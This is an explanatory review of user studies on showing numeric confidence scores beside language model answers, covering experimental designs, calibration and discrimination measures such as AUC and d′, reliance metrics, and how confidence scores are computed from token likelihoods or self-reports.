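# User studies that show numeric confidence alongside language model answers

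## What the experiments ask and how they measure it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, give fluent answers that read much the same whether they are right or wrong. Since 2023, researchers have added confidence scores to these answers. A confidence score is a number, usually a percentage, meant to show how likely the answer is to be correct. Researchers compare scored answers with unscored answers, which have the same text but no number.

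The experiments test whether people who see a confidence score tell right answers from wrong ones better than people who see only the text. For example, a model asked which planet has the shortest day might answer Mercury, because it orbits the Sun in only 88 Earth days, faster than any other planet. The fact about the orbit is true, but the answer is wrong, because Jupiter has the shortest day, at about ten hours. A reader who would have believed the text alone may look it up if "62% confident" appears below it. That helps, but the same reader will also see 62% under right answers. If they doubt those just as much, the score has made them more cautious without helping them see which answers to doubt.

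### From the model to the decision

A confidence score passes through several steps before it can change a decision. First, a program computes the score. Some programs use token likelihood, the probability the model gave to a word or word-piece when generating it. Others use self-reported confidence, a percentage the model writes when asked how sure it is; sampling agreement, the share of repeated answers to the same question that have the same meaning; or trained confidence, a probability of correctness from a model fine-tuned on answers already graded right or wrong. A designer then chooses a display, such as a percentage beside the answer, a bar, or a tint on individual words. The reader has to notice the display and interpret it, and 62% may mean "probably right" to one person and "little better than a coin toss" to another. Finally, the reader weighs the number against their own knowledge,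 the plausibility of the prose and the effort of checking, and decides.

Without the display, most of this information doesn't reach the reader. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example in which the model assigns a probability of 0.46 to the option it picks in a multiple-choice question, while a person who reads only its explanation puts the chance that it is right at 0.95. A number on the screen could close that gap if the score is informative and readers notice it, interpret it correctly and give it more weight than the prose. If an experiment finds no benefit, that result alone doesn't show which of these conditions failed.

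### The usual experiment

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports a typical experiment. Its 192 participants, recruited online, answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of a language model. The researchers had generated the model's answers beforehand with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and chosen them so that four were right and four wrong. They randomly assigned participants to four groups of 48. One group saw plain text. The other three saw the same text with either the model's self-reported confidence score for the whole answer, scores for separate steps of the reasoning, or shading on individual words. Participants could open links or search the web before choosing between two options. They also rated their confidence in the model's answer and in their own on five-point scales.

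Every group reads the same prose and participants are assigned to versions at random, so a difference between groups must come from the display or from chance, which the statistics estimate. Half the answers are right and half are wrong so that each participant sees enough mistakes for researchers to measure how they treat them. If a model were right 95% of the time, a participant who judged twenty answers would see only about one mistake. However, the even mix means that the share of errors no longer matches the share in ordinary use. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025), which also showed good and bad advice equally often on multiple-choice questions, cautions that its participants' results don't indicate how well people would do with GPT-4o in practice.

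In some experiments, participants estimate a probability instead of making a choice. Steyvers and colleagues had each participant read 40 answers and rate how likely each was to be correct. They showed no numeric confidence, so the ratings measure how much the wording alone conveys, but the same task also works with a score on the screen. A rating gives more detail than a choice, because someone who would accept two answers may rate one at 55% and the other at 95%. But it does not show whether that person would have acted on the answer or checked it.

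### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence scores can be good in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely the scores match the share of answers that are right, so 70% of the answers scored 70% should be right. Discrimination is how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Score A assigns 70% to every answer, so it is perfectly calibrated but can't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones. Score B assigns 99% to each right answer and 95% to each wrong one. It is poorly calibrated, because it averages about 98% for a model that is right 70% of the time, but it separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. A user who had learned that 95% means "wrong" could use score B to reject every error, while one who took 95% at face value would accept them all.

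Researchers commonly measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by stated probability, find the size of the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. Score A has an error of 0, and score B, with bins ten points wide, has an error of about 0.28. The measure doesn't show the direction of the gaps, so the same value can come from overconfidence, underconfidence or a mixture.

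For discrimination the usual measure is the AUC, short for "area under the curve" and also written AUROC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one:

AUC = (pairs in which the right answer has the higher rating) ÷ (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The formula in Steyvers and colleagues' paper counts only strict wins and gives nothing for ties, so score A would have an AUC of 0. The common convention adds half a point for each tie, which raises score A to 0.5. Score B has an AUC of 1 under either rule.

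Both measures apply to people's ratings as well as to a model's scores. The AUC of the model's scores measures how well they separate right answers from wrong ones, while the AUC of readers' ratings measures how well readers do so, with or without seeing the scores. A display works only if it raises the readers' AUC, but the AUC of the scores still matters a good deal. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses a mathematical model of people who receive AI advice to show that, in some settings, people can make better decisions with a less accurate AI whose confidence separates its right and wrong answers well than with a more accurate one whose confidence separates them poorly.

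### From acceptance rates to d′

When participants accept or reject each answer, accepting a wrong one is overreliance and rejecting a right one is underreliance. The basic measures are the percentage of right answers they accept and the percentage of wrong answers they accept. Subtracting the second from the first gives the simplest measure of discrimination, which is how well participants tell right answers from wrong ones. A person who accepts everything or rejects everything scores zero.

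Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that grew out of research on how observers pick a faint signal out of noise, goes a step further. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to people who receive advice from an AI. The theory supposes that each answer leaves the reader with some impression of correctness, stronger or weaker. The impressions from right answers form a bell curve, those from wrong answers form another of the same width, and the reader accepts whatever lies above a personal cut-off. Two numbers then describe the reader:

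d′ = z(acceptance of right answers) − z(acceptance of wrong answers)

criterion = −½ × [z(acceptance of right answers) + z(acceptance of wrong answers)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 16% about −1. The first number, d′ ("d-prime"), also called sensitivity, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. A d′ of 0 means the person cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. The second number, the criterion, measures the person's general readiness to accept answers. A negative value means the person leans towards accepting, and a positive value means they lean towards rejecting. The theory needs two numbers because people can move their cut-off without moving the curves.

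The formula can fail in short experiments. A participant who accepts all four right answers has a rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a standard correction, which adds 0.5 to the count of positive responses and 1 to the number of trials. With four right and four wrong answers, a participant who makes no mistakes then has acceptance rates of 90% for right answers and 10% for wrong ones, which gives the highest possible d′, 2.56. Because this maximum depends on the number of questions, values of d′ from experiments with very different numbers of questions are hard to compare.

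### Why fewer accepted errors can mislead

Suppose participants judge a model's answers to yes/no questions, and half of the answers are right. Because there are only two options, a participant who rejects a wrong answer gives the right one. Without a confidence score, participants accept 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. With a score, they accept 80% and 50%.

| | Without a score | With a score |
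|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 90% | 80% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 60% | 50% |
| Difference | 30 points | 30 points |
| d′ | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| Criterion | −0.77 | −0.42 |
| Accuracy with 50 right and 50 wrong answers | 65% | 65% |
| Accuracy with 30 right and 70 wrong answers | 55% | 59% |
| Accuracy with 80 right and 20 wrong answers | 80% | 74% |

Overreliance falls by ten points, but participants also reject ten more of every hundred right answers. Reporting only the drop in overreliance would make the result look like a success. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the losses cancel the gains and accuracy stays at 65%. d′ drops from about 1.03 to 0.84, and the criterion moves towards zero, meaning that participants accept answers less readily.

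Accuracy is no more reliable a measure, because whether it rises or falls depends on the mix of right and wrong answers the experimenter chose. With 30 right and 70 wrong answers, the same people behaving the same way improve from 55% to 59%, because there are more errors for them to catch by being warier. With 80 right and 20 wrong, their accuracy falls by six points.

Researchers studying other kinds of AI advice have made the same point. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* that team accuracy cannot be used to diagnose the problem, since the same gain can come from accepting correct advice more often or from better distinguishing correct advice from incorrect advice. Schoeffer et al. show in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* that people can expect higher accuracy if they follow a good AI more often, even blindly. The rate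 of reliance alone is even less informative. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of people who follow an AI two thirds of the time when it is right two thirds of the time. If they override exactly its errors, they reach 100% accuracy; if they override only correct advice, they reach 33.3%.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separately measures the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little and the loss from relying on it in the wrong cases. It compares a real person with two ideal decision-makers who read every cue perfectly. One is free to choose how often to rely on the AI, and the other must rely on it exactly as often as the person does. The gap in performance between the two ideals is the first loss, and the gap between the constrained ideal and the person is the second.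 A display that changed only people's general readiness to accept the AI's answers could reduce the first loss without changing the second.

The appropriate test is the interaction between score condition and answer correctness, which measures whether the gap in acceptance between right and wrong answers is larger among people who saw a score than among people who did not. Villavicencio and colleagues specify a statistical model with this kind of interaction (correctness × condition), but their methods section limits it to the groups that saw some form of uncertainty. Testing whether a score works better than plain text would also require including the group that saw no score.

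The result of this test also depends on the scale. In percentage points the example shows no interaction, because the gap in acceptance between right and wrong answers is 30 points with or without a score. Regression models for yes/no outcomes usually work with odds, and on that scale there is an interaction. Without a score, the odds of accepting are 9 to 1 for a right answer and 1.5 to 1 for a wrong one, a ratio of 6. With a score, they are 4 to 1 and 1 to 1, a ratio of 4. The odds ratio, like d′, shows worse discrimination with a score.

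The disagreement arises because moving a cut-off along two bell curves does not lower both acceptance rates equally. If people had kept their d′ of 1.03 and only become wary enough to accept 80% of the right answers, they would have accepted about 43% of the wrong ones. They actually accepted 50%, so by this calculation they also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The plain difference between the two rates has a weakness too, since added wariness alone would have raised it from 30 to 37 points, and accuracy in the even mix to 69%, with no change in d′. How far to trust d′ over the difference depends on whether the bell curves describe people's impressions, which can't be determined from one pair of acceptance rates. Ratings help because they show how people would sort the answers at many cut-offs. A result is least open to dispute when people accept fewer wrong answers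 and no fewer right ones, because every measure above then improves, whatever the mix of right and wrong answers.

Interactions are also hard to detect. In a balanced experiment with independent responses, the standard error of a difference between two gaps is twice that of an overall shift in acceptance, so detecting an interaction of the same size in percentage points takes about four times as many responses. A non-significant interaction in a small study does not rule out a modest benefit or a modest harm.

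### Comparing first and final answers

For other measures, participants answer once on their own and again after seeing the model's answer. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of how appropriately people rely on AI advice and found this order in 20 of them.

The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) also shows why studies commonly record more than the final answer. Researchers cannot use that answer alone to distinguish participants who followed the AI from those who had already reached the same answer.

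When the first answer and the advice differ, four things can happen, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists them in plain terms. If the advice is right and the person was wrong, the person either switches (correct AI reliance) or stays put (incorrect self-reliance). If the advice is wrong and the person was right, they either stay put (correct self-reliance) or switch (overreliance). Two rates follow:

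relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ all cases of right advice against a wrong first answer

relative self-reliance = refusals of wrong advice ÷ all cases of wrong advice against a right first answer

Say a participant disagrees with the model 40 times, and the model is right in 20 of these cases. The participant switches to the model's answer in 14 of those 20, so relative AI reliance is 70%. In the other 20, the participant keeps their own answer 12 times, so relative self-reliance is 60%. In signal detection terms, the participant accepts 70% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice, which gives a d′ of 0.78. Berger and colleagues compute d′ this way, from disagreements alone, so their values are not directly comparable with a d′ based on every answer a person saw.

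Bo and colleagues use the same two rates for language model advice, with one change. When both the first answer and the advice are wrong, as can happen with five options, they count a switch as overreliance and a refusal as correct, because switching gains nothing. They then divide the acceptance rate for right advice by the acceptance rate for wrong advice to get the appropriate reliance ratio. A value of 1 means that people follow the model equally often whether it is right or wrong. If the percentages in the worked example came from disagreements, the ratio would rise from 1.5 to 1.6 while d′ fell. The ratio can therefore rise when people accept advice less often, even if they have become worse at telling right advice from wrong.

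Other common measures don't depend on whether the answers are correct. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of final decisions that match the system's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the system's answer. Each appears in 8 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, compared with 16 for plain accuracy and 10 for relative AI reliance.

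Asking participants for their own answer before showing them the model's advice affects their behaviour as well as what can be measured. Bo and colleagues did this partly to make paid online participants engage with the task, and they argue that showing the advice at once can produce artificially high overreliance. However, many people who consult a chatbot have not formed an answer of their own, so the one-step design may be closer to how they use it. The two-step measures also exclude every case in which the participant and the model agree from the start. Those cases matter for studies of confidence scores, because a low score could be most useful when it makes a reader doubt a mistake they share with the model.

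### Computed and assigned scores

Some experiments display confidence scores computed from a model. Others display scores that the experimenter assigned, which may be unrelated to whether the answers are correct. Raees and Papangelis found a similar division in research on AI advice generally, where 15 of the 22 studies used an actual system and 7 used a simulated one.

Experiments that show computed confidence scores test the whole process from the model's output to the reader's decision. If readers tell correct answers from incorrect ones more accurately with the scores than with plain text, the result shows only that this score, displayed this way, helped these readers with these questions. If they don't, the acceptance rates alone don't show whether the scores were poor or readers ignored good ones. The AUC of the scores on the experiment's answers, which measures how well they separate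 correct answers from incorrect ones, would help distinguish these explanations.

That AUC has to be computed from the answers participants saw, because the choice of questions can change it. If a researcher picks equal numbers of high and low scores among both the right and the wrong answers, the score no longer separates right from wrong, even though a model computed every number. Villavicencio and colleagues balanced their eight questions for correctness and for the size of the uncertainty. With so few questions, chance can also make a score look much better or worse than it is across thousands of questions.

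When experimenters assign the confidence scores themselves, they can isolate how the number affects readers. If one group sees an answer with 90% and another sees the same answer with 60%, any difference in acceptance comes from the number. Such a study can show whether people respond to a percentage, how strongly, and whether a low one reduces acceptance more than a high one increases it. If the scores are unrelated to correctness, however, the study cannot show that they help people find errors. An ideal reader would ignore such scores, and a reader who follows them will reject some right answers and accept some wrong ones.

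Mishra and colleagues applied this principle to a different cue. Their 240 participants judged used-car prices with help from an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications, and some could see whether the two kinds of evidence agreed. The researchers fixed the AI's accuracy at 75% whether the evidence agreed or conflicted, so agreement did not indicate whether the advice was correct. Seeing agreement still made participants follow the advice more, which suggests that it persuaded them without improving their judgment.

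An experimenter can also assign high scores to right answers and low scores to wrong ones. Because the scores separate the two perfectly, the experiment measures how much people use an ideal signal. Any improvement shows what a display might achieve with far better scores than a model may be able to produce.

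## How well people judge answers that carry no number

A confidence score has to improve on what readers can already judge from the text. Steyvers and colleagues measured how well readers judge answers without a score in experiments published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025. The 301 participants, native English speakers in the United States, rated a language model's answers from the text alone. The researchers also computed the model's confidence in each answer from token likelihoods but did not show it to participants, so they could compare how well the readers' ratings and the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

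### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

In the first experiment, 122 participants read the explanations that the models wrote by default. Two groups judged answers to multiple-choice exam questions, from high-school to professional level. One group's answers came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the other's from Google's PaLM2. A third group judged a model's short answers to trivia questions. The paper calls this model GPT-4o, but the methods section specifies the smaller GPT-4o mini.

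The researchers picked questions so that the models' hidden confidence was spread roughly evenly from low to high. Models are usually confident on these kinds of questions, so the selected answers were right less often than usual. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions right, but only 63% of the 336 in the experiment. GPT-3.5 got 55% of its selected questions right, and PaLM2 got 50%.

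| Source of the answers | Calibration error, hidden confidence | Calibration error, readers | AUC, hidden confidence | AUC, readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

Steyvers and colleagues compare readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, which readers don't see. They call the difference in calibration error the calibration gap and the difference in AUC the discrimination gap.

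The calibration gap was only 0.024 for trivia but wide for multiple-choice questions, mainly because readers overestimated how often the models were right. The gap also depends on which questions the researchers chose. A reader who gave every trivia answer an 85% chance of being right would be perfectly calibrated on the full sample but 22 points too high on the selected one. Some of the overestimation may therefore come from people applying a reasonable general impression of chatbots to an unusually hard set of questions.

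The discrimination gap is harder to attribute to the choice of questions, since someone who rates every answer 85% can't tell right from wrong in either set. The gap was also similar in all three groups. Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the ratings follow the normal distributions assumed in signal detection theory, the AUCs correspond to a d′ of 0.3 to 0.4 for readers and 0.9 to 1.1 for the model's hidden confidence.

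These readers had little knowledge of their own to draw on. In the multiple-choice experiments, they also chose an answer after seeing the model's, and they picked the same one 82% of the time. When they picked a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Participants who thought they knew a topic well did not judge GPT-3.5's answers on it detectably better than those who didn't (AUCs of 0.600 and 0.579). The baseline of about 0.6 therefore applies to people who can't check the answers from memory. An expert might judge the same text much better, in which case a confidence score would add less.

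### How wording and length change belief

The second experiment tested which features of the text readers respond to. The researchers prompted the models to begin each explanation with a statement that they were not sure, somewhat sure or sure of the answer. They combined each level with three lengths: a long explanation, a short one, and a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". The median length was 9 words for the bare statements and, depending on the model, 24 to 34 for the short explanations and 64 to 115 for the long ones. Another 179 people took part, and each saw a given question in only one of the nine versions.

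Across participants, each question appeared about equally often in every version, so the wording was unrelated to whether the answer was right. Readers still believed "somewhat sure" answers more than "not sure" ones, and "sure" answers most. The Bayes factor for each of these two increases was above 100 with every model, meaning the data were over 100 times more probable if the wording made a difference than if it made none.

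Readers also gave higher ratings to long explanations than to short ones (a Bayes factor of 25) and to short ones than to bare statements (above 100). The extra text didn't help them find mistakes. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 is moderate evidence that there was no real difference. The underlying answers were the same at every length, so longer text made people more willing to believe both right and wrong answers.

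Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models might write more persuasively than their hidden confidence warrants. Developers train models on human preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. A model that has committed to an answer may also produce whatever text best supports it. The experiments did not test either idea.

Longer answers may not always be harder to judge. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people to judge 15 GPT-5 answers to critical-thinking questions, ranging from 42 to 150 words. By their statistical model's estimate, participants caught 54% of errors in medium-length answers, 25% in short ones and 31% in long ones. Only seven answers contained errors, so each figure is based on a few questions, which may have differed in difficulty. The study therefore gives little reason to prefer a particular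 length.

### Selecting the answers whose wording matched the confidence

If readers follow wording that has no connection with correctness, wording tied to the hidden confidence might help them. Steyvers and colleagues tested this with their existing data. They set two thresholds on the hidden confidence and kept only the ratings of "not sure" explanations below the lower threshold, "somewhat sure" explanations between the two, and "sure" explanations above the higher one. For GPT-3.5 the thresholds were 0.65 and 0.75, so a rating of an answer with a hidden confidence of 0.9 counted only if the participant had seen the "sure" wording.

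They then compared the remaining ratings with those from the first experiment, in which other people had read the default explanations.

| Source of the answers | Readers' calibration error, matched wording | Readers' AUC, matched wording | Share of the discrimination gap closed | Bayes factor for the higher AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.150 | 0.694 | 65% | above 100 |
| PaLM2 | 0.225 | 0.652 | 35% | 6.48 |
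| GPT-4o mini | 0.111 | 0.689 | 51% | above 100 |

Both gaps narrowed with every model. For trivia, readers' calibration error fell below that of the hidden confidence. In a further experiment with 81 people, the models rewrote their default multiple-choice explanations to sound more or less sure. The AUCs were similar, at 0.678 for GPT-3.5 and 0.689 for PaLM2.

The reported improvements are probably too large. The researchers chose the thresholds that gave the best combination of calibration and AUC on the same ratings they then reported, so the thresholds partly fit chance patterns in those ratings. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried, the AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.649, which closes a little over a third of the gap instead of two thirds, although the average includes unreasonable thresholds. The selection also keeps only the one wording out of three that fits each question. This leaves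 about 13 of each participant's 40 ratings, which is a small number for computing an AUC.

No participant used a system whose wording reliably followed its confidence. UC Irvine's announcement (2025) describes the wording as linked to the model's internal confidence during the experiment, but the researchers made that link afterwards, by choosing which ratings to count. People who used a system with reliable wording for weeks might learn to rely on the wording more than these participants did, or they might stop noticing it.

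The evidence is even more indirect for confidence scores, because participants saw only words, never a number. The prompts also changed more than the opening phrase. They asked the model to explain why it was not sure, so many of the "not sure" explanations gave reasons for doubt. One short explanation for GPT-3.5's correct answer A began by doubting it and ended by naming D as the correct answer. If a designer puts "45%" below a default explanation, the confident prose stays, and the reader has to decide which to believe. The experiment shows that the model's hidden confidence contained information readers lacked and that readers responded to a simple cue about certainty, but we can't tell from it how much of the benefit would remain if the cue were a percentage.

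In the multiple-choice experiments, participants who saw matched wording were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers were no more accurate. Rejecting a doubtful answer still left three other options, and they didn't know enough to choose among them. A numeric score would have the same limit wherever readers can't check an answer or find a better one.

### What else helps readers of unscored answers

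Readers can check an answer that comes with sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Participants saw responses from "Theta", a fictional system whose text the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer, right or wrong, came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

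| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

When people saw only the answer, they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of pilot participants got right, so the wrong answer usually looked more plausible. Explanations raised acceptance of both kinds of answer. Sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, as a confidence score should, and the interaction between sources and correctness was significant (p = 0.002).

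Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, and people clicked in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click. Participants chose whether to click, so the more careful ones may account for part of this difference. The sources were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, whereas invented or irrelevant ones could make a wrong answer look better supported.

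Contradictions in an explanation can also make readers doubt the answer. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Kim and colleagues found these contradictions in the generated text and did not assign them at random, so the three questions may simply have been easier to get right. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted themselves, so people might reject a right answer just as readily if its explanation contained a contradiction.

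People often miss even a plain contradiction in an answer. Friedman and colleagues created wrong answers by changing only the final conclusion, so the reasoning before it pointed to a different answer. Some participants wrote that the answer seemed to switch at the end, but by the estimates above, participants accepted between 46% and 75% of these wrong answers, depending on length.

Another approach is to give readers the case against the answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had five groups of 25 people judge DeepSeek R1's answers to science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek R1 is a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. People who saw only the answer accepted 60.4% of the right answers and 54.2% of the wrong ones. Those who also saw an explanation arguing for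 the answer accepted 74.0% and 58.0%. Those who saw arguments for and against it accepted 67.7% and 46.9%, which is more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people accepted when they saw only the answer.

People who read the model's full reasoning accepted 75.0% of right answers and 54.0% of wrong ones. That 21-point difference was the same as with the two-sided explanation, although Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. With about 100 right and 100 wrong answers judged in each group, the standard error for comparing two such differences is roughly ten points, so the experiment is too small to rank the formats. The results do suggest that longer text can sometimes help people distinguish right answers from wrong ones, contrary to the result for GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o mini. This may be because full reasoning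 shows where a model had difficulty.

### What newer models change

Newer models have superseded all three that Steyvers and colleagues used. Google shut down its main developer interface for PaLM models in August 2024, though the shutdown notice did not cover its Vertex AI cloud service. The calibration gap is the result most likely to change as models improve. If a model is right more often and people's trust in it stays the same, they will overestimate it less, even though they are no better at spotting its mistakes.

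Readers have trouble telling right answers from wrong ones when they can't check an answer from their own knowledge and the text reads much the same either way. This difficulty depends less directly on the model's accuracy. The experiments with DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5 suggest that it persists, since participants still accepted around half or more of the wrong answers in most conditions. But newer systems may make different mistakes and present their answers differently, with sources or summaries of their reasoning, so the AUC of 0.59 measured on GPT-3.5's explanations may not hold for them.

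The hidden confidence in these experiments was typical by later standards. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results and finds that confidence signals on realistic factual questions mostly have AUCs between 0.70 and 0.85, a range that includes all three models here. Neither Palod and colleagues nor Friedman and colleagues measured the models' confidence in the answers they showed participants, so their results can't establish the size of the discrimination gap for newer models.

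## How the number is produced and how much it could help

The four ways of computing a confidence score need different access to the model, use different amounts of compute, and fail on different answers. A reader who sees "70%" can't tell which method produced it.

### Token likelihoods in multiple-choice questions

Before a language model writes each token (a word or part of a word), it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The answer to a multiple-choice question can be a single letter, so a program needs the probabilities from only one step. It gives the model the question and the options, followed by "Answer:", and reads the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token.

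Suppose these are 0.42, 0.21, 0.05 and 0.02. The remaining 0.30 belongs to other tokens, such as "The". The program ignores those and rescales the four letters so that they add up to 1:

confidence in A = p(A) ÷ [p(A) + p(B) + p(C) + p(D)] = 0.42 ÷ 0.70 = 0.60

This is the probability that the model would write A, which may differ from the probability that A is right. For models trained only to predict text, the two are often close on exam questions. The further training that turns such a model into a chat assistant widens the gap. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports this effect in six open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from 57 subjects, the average calibration error across all four options was 0.06 before assistant training and 0.22 after it,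 with the questions in the usual chat format, while accuracy rose by almost five points. The size of the effect varied widely between models. The error rose from 0.057 to 0.109 for Llama 3.1 70B, and from 0.062 to 0.421 for the much smaller Gemma 3 4B.

Chat models also tend to open with a word such as "Certainly", in which case the first token's probabilities carry little information about the answer options. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues avoided this by supplying "Answer:" as the start of the model's reply.

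### Asking the model whether an answer is true

An open question has no letters to compare, but a program can turn any answer into a yes/no question. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, describe a version in which the program shows the model the question and the proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and computes

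P(true) = p("true") ÷ [p("true") + p("false")]

If the model gives "true" a probability of 0.54 and "false" 0.18, the score is 0.75. The length and phrasing of the answer don't enter the formula, because the program reads the probabilities of single words. Computing the score takes one extra short pass through the model.

The main weakness is that models tend to assign a higher probability of being correct to an answer that appears as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the model whether each of four options was correct, placing the option first in the model's side of the conversation and then in the user's message. P(true) was on average 15.8 percentage points higher when the option appeared as the model's own answer, and 7.6 points higher for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The researchers supplied all four options, including ones the model would not have chosen, so the effect may be larger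 or smaller for answers a model actually gives.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that moving the answer into the user's message reduced the calibration error of P(true) by 0.098 on average. This is an easy way to lower the confidence numbers, but the researchers didn't report AUCs, so it may not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Why length and paraphrase spoil likelihoods for open answers

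A program can also work directly with the probabilities of all the tokens in an open answer. Their product is the likelihood of the whole answer, but each extra token multiplies it by a number below 1, so a long answer scores lower than a short one with the same content. Perplexity corrects for length by averaging:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p)

Here N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability of each token given everything before it. A perplexity of 1 means the model assigned a probability of 1 to every token, and higher values mean more uncertainty. For a three-token answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the perplexity is 1.41. Its reciprocal, 0.71, is the geometric mean of the probabilities and can serve as a score between 0 and 1.

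The average hides doubt about a single important word. Suppose a model names a film's director and gives the name, a single token, a probability of 0.3. The score is 0.30 if the answer is only the name, but 0.87 if the name, with the same probability, ends a ten-token sentence whose other nine tokens each have a probability of 0.98. Displays that mark uncertain words individually avoid this averaging.

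Paraphrase causes a separate problem because token likelihoods combine uncertainty about what is true with uncertainty about how to phrase it. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) point out in *Semantic Entropy Probes* that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all mean the same thing. A model may put nearly all its probability on answers that name Paris but split it among these phrasings, so each looks uncertain.

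Kapoor and colleagues compared multiple-choice MMLU with a version that left out the options. As Llama and Mistral models became more accurate, their option probabilities generally became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Without the options, perplexity was mostly a poor guide to whether an answer was right, and it did not improve in the same way. Perplexity does better on short factual questions. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, report that it had AUCs between 0.68 and 0.81 for two large open-weight models on three sets of such questions. This may be partly because short answers leave less room for padding and paraphrase, but the models were also newer.

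### Which commercial models provide token likelihoods

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its token likelihoods, but the provider of a commercial model decides whether to return them through its API. Tao and colleagues describe these likelihoods as typically unavailable, and *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of self-reported confidence, reports that they are often unavailable for the leading commercial models.

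Some researchers do get token likelihoods from commercial models. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, used option probabilities from GPT-4o and a preview of Google's Gemini Flash 3. Kumaran works at Google DeepMind, so outside customers may not be able to get the same data from Gemini. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' P(true) results for GPT-5.2 suggest that they had token likelihoods for that model too. A program without token likelihoods can approximate the probabilities by asking the same question many times and counting the replies, but this costs much more. These studies don't establish which commercial models on sale in October 2026 return token likelihoods, and providers can change access from one release to the next.

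### Self-reported confidence

Self-reported confidence works with any model that follows instructions. After the model answers, the program sends a prompt such as Kapoor and colleagues' "Provide the probability that your answer is correct" and reads the number from the reply. When a reply contained no usable number, Kapoor and colleagues recorded it as 0.5, so a few of the 0.5 scores in such data may be formatting failures.

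Models' confidence ratings tend to be high. In one of Kumaran's tests, more than 98% of the ratings from Gemma 4 31B were exactly 100, although every model in that part of the study answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. With so many ties, the AUC would have been only about 0.52 even if every lower rating had been for a wrong answer.

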